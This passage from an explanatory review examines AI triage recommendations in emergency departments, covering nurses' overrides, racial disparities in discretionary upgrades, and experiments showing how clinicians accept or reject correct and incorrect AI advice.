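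The nurses hadn't seen those recommendations, so their very high rate of less urgent ratings can't be counted as downward overrides. Some might have chosen level 2 if the software had pointed out a high-risk complaint. The figure also can't be compared with the override rates in the Canadian studies, because nurses there entered the criteria directly into the software, whereas an algorithm run on old records has to infer from notes written for another purpose whether a patient met them.

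The algorithm worked partly by matching keywords, which is a serious limitation at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, where ESI relies on the nurse's judgement of risk. The keyword "chest pain" in a nurse's note doesn't distinguish a 22-year-old who has been coughing for a week from a patient who is clutching his chest and looks terrified.

#### What the admission rates show

The algorithm's ratings still added information to the nurses' triage levels, whether it rated patients as more or less urgent than the nurses did. Among patients whom nurses placed at the same level, those the algorithm rated as more urgent were more likely to be admitted to hospital.

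These findings don't establish that the algorithm was right and the nurses were wrong, as the invented admission rates below illustrate.

| | Nurse chose level 2 | Nurse chose level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm put at level 2 | 45% | 28% |
| Algorithm put at level 3 | 30% | 14% |

Among patients whom the nurse put at level 3, the rate is 28% if the algorithm put them at level 2 and 14% if it did not. Among patients whom the algorithm put at level 3, the rate is 30% if the nurse put them at level 2 and 14% if she did not. Each level therefore adds information that the other lacks, and in this example a hospital that replaced the nurse's level with the algorithm's would lose about as much information as it gained.

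Such an algorithm would most sensibly be used as a prompt. If a nurse chose level 3, it could display a message that the patient seems to meet a level 2 criterion, much as KATE does. Whether that helps depends on which patients she then moves up, and data from nurses who never saw the prompt can't show that.

### Race, ethnicity and the benefit of the doubt

Romero Milà and colleagues also compared how nurses treated patients of different racial and ethnic groups whom the algorithm had put at the same level. The differences were largest when the algorithm assigned level 3 and the nurse chose level 2.

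In these discretionary upgrades, the algorithm did not identify a written criterion that called for level 2, so the nurse moved the patient up because something worried her. Romero Milà and colleagues interpret the pattern as a matter of who gets the "benefit of the doubt". The rules leave the nurse little room to treat people differently when a patient plainly meets a criterion, but in unclear cases her decision depends on how seriously she takes the patient's account and how ill the patient looks to her.

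*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) reports a similar pattern in children. Demographic disparities were greatest among children with normal vital signs, when staff have the fewest objective signs to guide them. The paper also cites earlier research in which Black adults got less urgent ESI levels than White adults, and children's triage levels differed by race, both overall and for specific complaints such as fever.

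#### Other explanations

The main problem with the benefit-of-the-doubt reading is that the records leave out signs the nurse could see, such as pallor or sweating. If one group of patients whom the algorithm put at level 3 showed such signs more often than another, unbiased nurses would upgrade that group more often. This could easily happen if the groups differ in how ill people get before they come to an emergency department.

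Keyword matching could also distort the comparison, in either direction. If nurses wrote shorter notes for patients who speak little English, the algorithm would find fewer high-risk keywords and put some very sick patients at level 3. The nurses, who could see how sick these patients were, would give many of them a more urgent level. That would raise the upgrade rate for patients with short notes and could hide a real disadvantage. If nurses instead wrote fuller notes about the patients who worried them more, any bias in their concern would affect the notes and, through them, the algorithm's recommendations.

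One test of this reading would be to compare what happened to upgraded Black and White patients. If nurses demand stronger reasons before they upgrade a Black patient, the Black patients they upgrade should be sicker on average. Suppose 20% of upgraded White patients and 28% of upgraded Black patients were admitted. That would suggest a stricter standard for Black patients, though not conclusively, because the two groups might also differ in how many of their patients were clearly very ill. Doctors also decide who is admitted, and they may give some patients the benefit of the doubt more readily than others.

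Models trained on past admissions can reproduce such differences. The Mount Sinai model uses race as an input. In its data, White patients made up 28.5% of those admitted and 20.2% of those sent home, though age or illness may explain much of that gap. Leaving ethnicity out, as KATE's developers did, doesn't correct biased triage levels in the training data.

#### What software might change

Showing nurses the algorithm's level could narrow these gaps in two ways. If nurses saw level 3 and became less willing to upgrade anyone, they would treat the groups more alike, but some sick patients would lose an upgrade they would previously have received. If nurses saw level 2 for patients they would have left at level 3, they might upgrade more of the people they used to overlook. An average measure of fairness could be the same in both cases. The developers claim that TriageGO improved the detection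 of severe illness in marginalised groups at Yale, but that doesn't show which of these happened there.

Romero Milà and colleagues also project an effect on how long patients stay in the department. No nurse in their study used the algorithm, so this is an estimate, unlike the shorter stays measured at Yale. Any such projection depends on how many recommendations nurses would accept. It also depends on the queue, because accepting every recommendation would move many patients up to level 2 without adding beds or doctors.

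## Experiments with correct and incorrect recommendations

When a nurse accepts a recommendation on a real shift, nobody knows whether it is correct, and it may be impossible to tell later from the records. In an experiment, researchers can use cases with known answers and choose which recommendations will be wrong. They can then measure separately how often people accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

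An agreement rate combines acceptance of correct recommendations with acceptance of incorrect ones. In this invented example, two nurses each see 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them correct, and always choose the correct level when they override an incorrect one.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 870 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
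| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Final levels that are right | 94% | 82% |

Nurse A usually spots a bad recommendation. Nurse B accepts 90 of 100 recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, and ends up less accurate than the software alone. If she accepted those 90 even though her own assessment pointed to a different level, that is automation bias. Both nurses have the same agreement rate, so a hospital couldn't tell them apart from that rate alone.

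Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that tested how triage nurses respond to correct and incorrect acuity recommendations from a machine-learning tool or a language model. The closest experiments gave nurses other tasks or studied doctors.

### Language models and triage nurses

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, JMIR Medical Informatics, 2026) tested a language model on 236 past visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. The nurses in the study never saw the model's output, so it does not show how nurses respond to correct or incorrect recommendations. Before assigning one of five triage levels, the system looked up passages from the local triage guidelines and similar cases from a set of 3,000 other visits.

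Two nurses, each with more than ten years in emergency care, independently rated every case to set the reference standard, and a third settled their disagreements. The system matched their consensus in 80.2% of cases, compared with 54.2% for the same model without the look-ups.

Wong and Wong also checked what happened to 226 of the patients. The system identified 124 of the 130 who turned out to be severely ill, and the nurses on duty had identified 117. Nurses who accepted all its levels would therefore have caught seven more. It is unknown whether real nurses would have accepted the correct levels. Wong and Wong suggest using the system to flag doubtful levels to nurses, which would be a good way to find out.

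*Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients*, a press release from the European Society for Emergency Medicine (EUSEM), describes another comparison in which staff and an AI model triaged the same cases separately, so it doesn't test how staff respond to recommendations either. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old.

### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

The closest nursing experiment comes from Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University, who describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases on a screen and rated their concern about each patient on a ten-point scale. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw no AI help, a predicted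 percentage chance of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both.

Compared with working without help, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

The percentages seem to describe how well participants told emergencies from other patients, which would explain how a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4. A 100% loss would eliminate that three-point gap, and a 120% loss would mean she rated the other patients 0.6 points higher than the emergencies.

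Participants rated some emergencies as safe and some safe patients as emergencies. Some cases that nurses found easy without help became hard when a misleading prediction from the algorithm appeared beside them, even though the vital signs and test results were still on the screen. This comes close to directly demonstrating automation bias. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how participants interpreted the case, and they don't attribute the errors to laziness. They also found that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

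Such a tool could still look useful, because it could raise nurses' average performance while making them much worse with the patients it got wrong. As a rough calculation, suppose every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, 60% and 108%, the display would help on average if more than about 64% of predictions were good.

These findings apply to triage only to a limited extent. The study included twelve licensed nurses, too few to say much about experienced staff, and the task was monitoring intensive-care patients remotely.

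*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) found the same two-way effect among 223 doctors and nurses who assessed wounds in a simulation. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as probable, while incorrect ones pushed accuracy below its unaided level. The tenfold figure is presumably a ratio of odds, because a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. If unaided accuracy were 50%, ten times the odds would raise it to about 91%.

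### Doctors who made use of imperfect advice

Doctors making urgent decisions have done better. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers 12 written cases of injured children. They had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The researchers simulated the AI to control what it displayed, and some of its recommendations were wrong.

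Participants were more likely to decide correctly when they saw a summary of the patient's data and a recommendation than when they had no support, and they took no longer. The summary alone didn't clearly improve their decisions, but its results also didn't clearly differ from those of the summary with a recommendation. Many participants had made up their minds before the recommendation appeared at the end of the case. Some liked using it as a check, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them. The overall improvement doesn't show how participants did when the recommendation was wrong.

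*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested 228 US critical-care physicians on six difficult treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice was often poor. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time.

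The physicians must have replaced at least 36% of the poor recommendations with the best treatment. They chose the best treatment in 56.3% of cases, but the recommendation was good in only 31.8%. Even if they accepted every good recommendation, the remaining 24.5 percentage points must have come from the 68.2% of cases where the advice was poor.

This result is encouraging, but every group received advice, and the physicians might have done just as well or better without it. A plain recommendation worked better than a less prescriptive kind of advice, with which physicians chose optimally only 42.9% of the time. The researchers think that weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

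Only one of the experiments with doctors asked an explicit triage question and reported whether wrong answers were too urgent or not urgent enough. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians had to decide what to do about a patient with chest pain. Before any AI help, only 12% chose the right answer, which was aspirin and referral to the emergency department. The rest chose something less urgent, including 26% who would have sent the patient home for a week. Many of the improvements after AI help came on this question. Because nobody over-triaged at the start, it was a poor test of whether advice can make doctors too cautious.

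### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that would have corrected them. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, members of the public, not clinicians, judged how urgently written cases needed care, then consulted a symptom-checking app. When they were wrong and the app was right, they switched to the correct answer in 63 of 170 cases. When they were right and the app was wrong, they kept the correct answer in 21 of 29. In this group, at least, automation bias was the smaller problem, since eight correct answers were lost after wrong advice, while 107 answers stayed wrong despite correct advice.

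Physicians sometimes trust wrong recommendations and sometimes distrust correct ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports, for one model, an over-reliance rate of 27.4% (67 cases) and an aversion rate of 52.9% (37 cases). The counts suggest that the first rate is a share of the answers physicians trusted and the second a share of those they distrusted. If so, physicians trusted 67 of about 100 wrong answers and distrusted 37 of about 215 correct ones (roughly a sixth), which would make over-reliance the bigger problem despite its lower reported rate. The figures measure stated trust, which may differ from what a doctor would do with a patient.

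A low overall rate can hide the same problem. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported a trial in which pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). The AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so harmful adoptions occurred in 10% of the readings where it was wrong.

### Explanations and citations

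The experiments give little reason to think that explaining a recommendation, as TriageGO and KATE do, helps people reject bad advice. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), annotations had very little influence in the nursing experiment, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Giving the prediction as a percentage, about the closest these experiments come to a confidence score, didn't prevent the harm.

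An explanation may also raise doctors' trust in a system without making them follow its advice more closely. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, then showed them an estimate from one of two AI systems, only one of which provided explanations. Physicians who used that system gave it a median trust score of 7 out of 10, against 4 for the other, but the two groups moved their estimates towards the advice by a similar amount.

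Physicians typically moved their estimates a third of the way toward the AI's. A physician who put a patient's chance at 60% and saw 30% from the AI might settle on 50%. In 30% of cases, physicians didn't change their estimates. A nurse choosing among five acuity levels can't make such a partial adjustment, so a count of overrides would miss some of this influence.

Citations seem to have a stronger effect, though not always a good one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases unaided and then with a language model, producing 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

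| | Answer without a supporting citation | Answer with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Without a supporting citation, the physicians resisted nearly all the incorrect advice but also rejected two thirds of the correct advice. With a citation, they accepted most advice of either kind. By these figures, adding a citation gains 43 right answers per 100 cases when the advice is correct (first row) and loses 57 per 100 when it is incorrect (second row), so it improves overall accuracy only if first-row cases are at least a third more common than second-row cases.

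The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to decide that it did, which could explain some of the effect.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

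### Experience and time pressure

Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

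Experienced staff can also gain from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports a gain of 42.6 points among emergency medicine specialists looking for subtle cases of collapsed lung. So a hospital that let senior staff ignore the software would lose some benefit.

The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two studies of non-experts in the task. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were less likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, participants decided first, and those with less time were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation. Time pressure seems to make people keep the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. If nurses behave similarly, time pressure would increase agreement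 with TriageGO and reduce revisions after KATE's alerts.

Among pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. There were few such cases, so the study could easily have missed a change in frequency.

### From written cases to a crowded department

Written cases give the clinician and the software nearly the same information, so experiments that use them may test nurses where bad recommendations are hardest to spot. In real triage, nurses can also see and hear the patient, which is the main reason to expect their overrides to be better than those in an experiment.

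Other differences make the experiments' results too optimistic. Participants can usually read a case without interruption, whereas a triage nurse has a queue waiting. One nurse interviewed for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* valued the software for speeding up decisions, but wanting to decide faster is also a reason to check a recommendation less closely. Participants also don't have to find a bed for any patient they move to a more urgent level.

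Nurses in these experiments also work alone at a screen, so they don't have to argue with a colleague to reject a recommendation. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case where a nurse did. When a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman in a Nevada emergency department, the charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping out there, to start intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and realised that her kidneys might not cope. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, until a doctor overheard and ordered a different treatment. Hart had no trouble spotting the bad advice, but acting on it was hard. The alert didn't concern an acuity level, and one story can't show how often this happens.

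The frequency of errors also matters. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, compared with about one in 44 in the lung pathology trial. People may grow suspicious if they see a bad recommendation every few minutes, whereas a nurse who sees one a week may stop checking. Experiments with ten or twelve cases can't show this, and they don't give participants time to learn which patients the software tends to get wrong.

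Researchers could simulate triage more realistically, without putting patients at risk, by using actors as patients, ordinary interruptions and a few deliberately wrong acuity recommendations among many correct ones. Shanghai would be a sensible place to try this. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments there in 2025, all of whom had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. It measured their intention to use the system, not what they did when the system was wrong.
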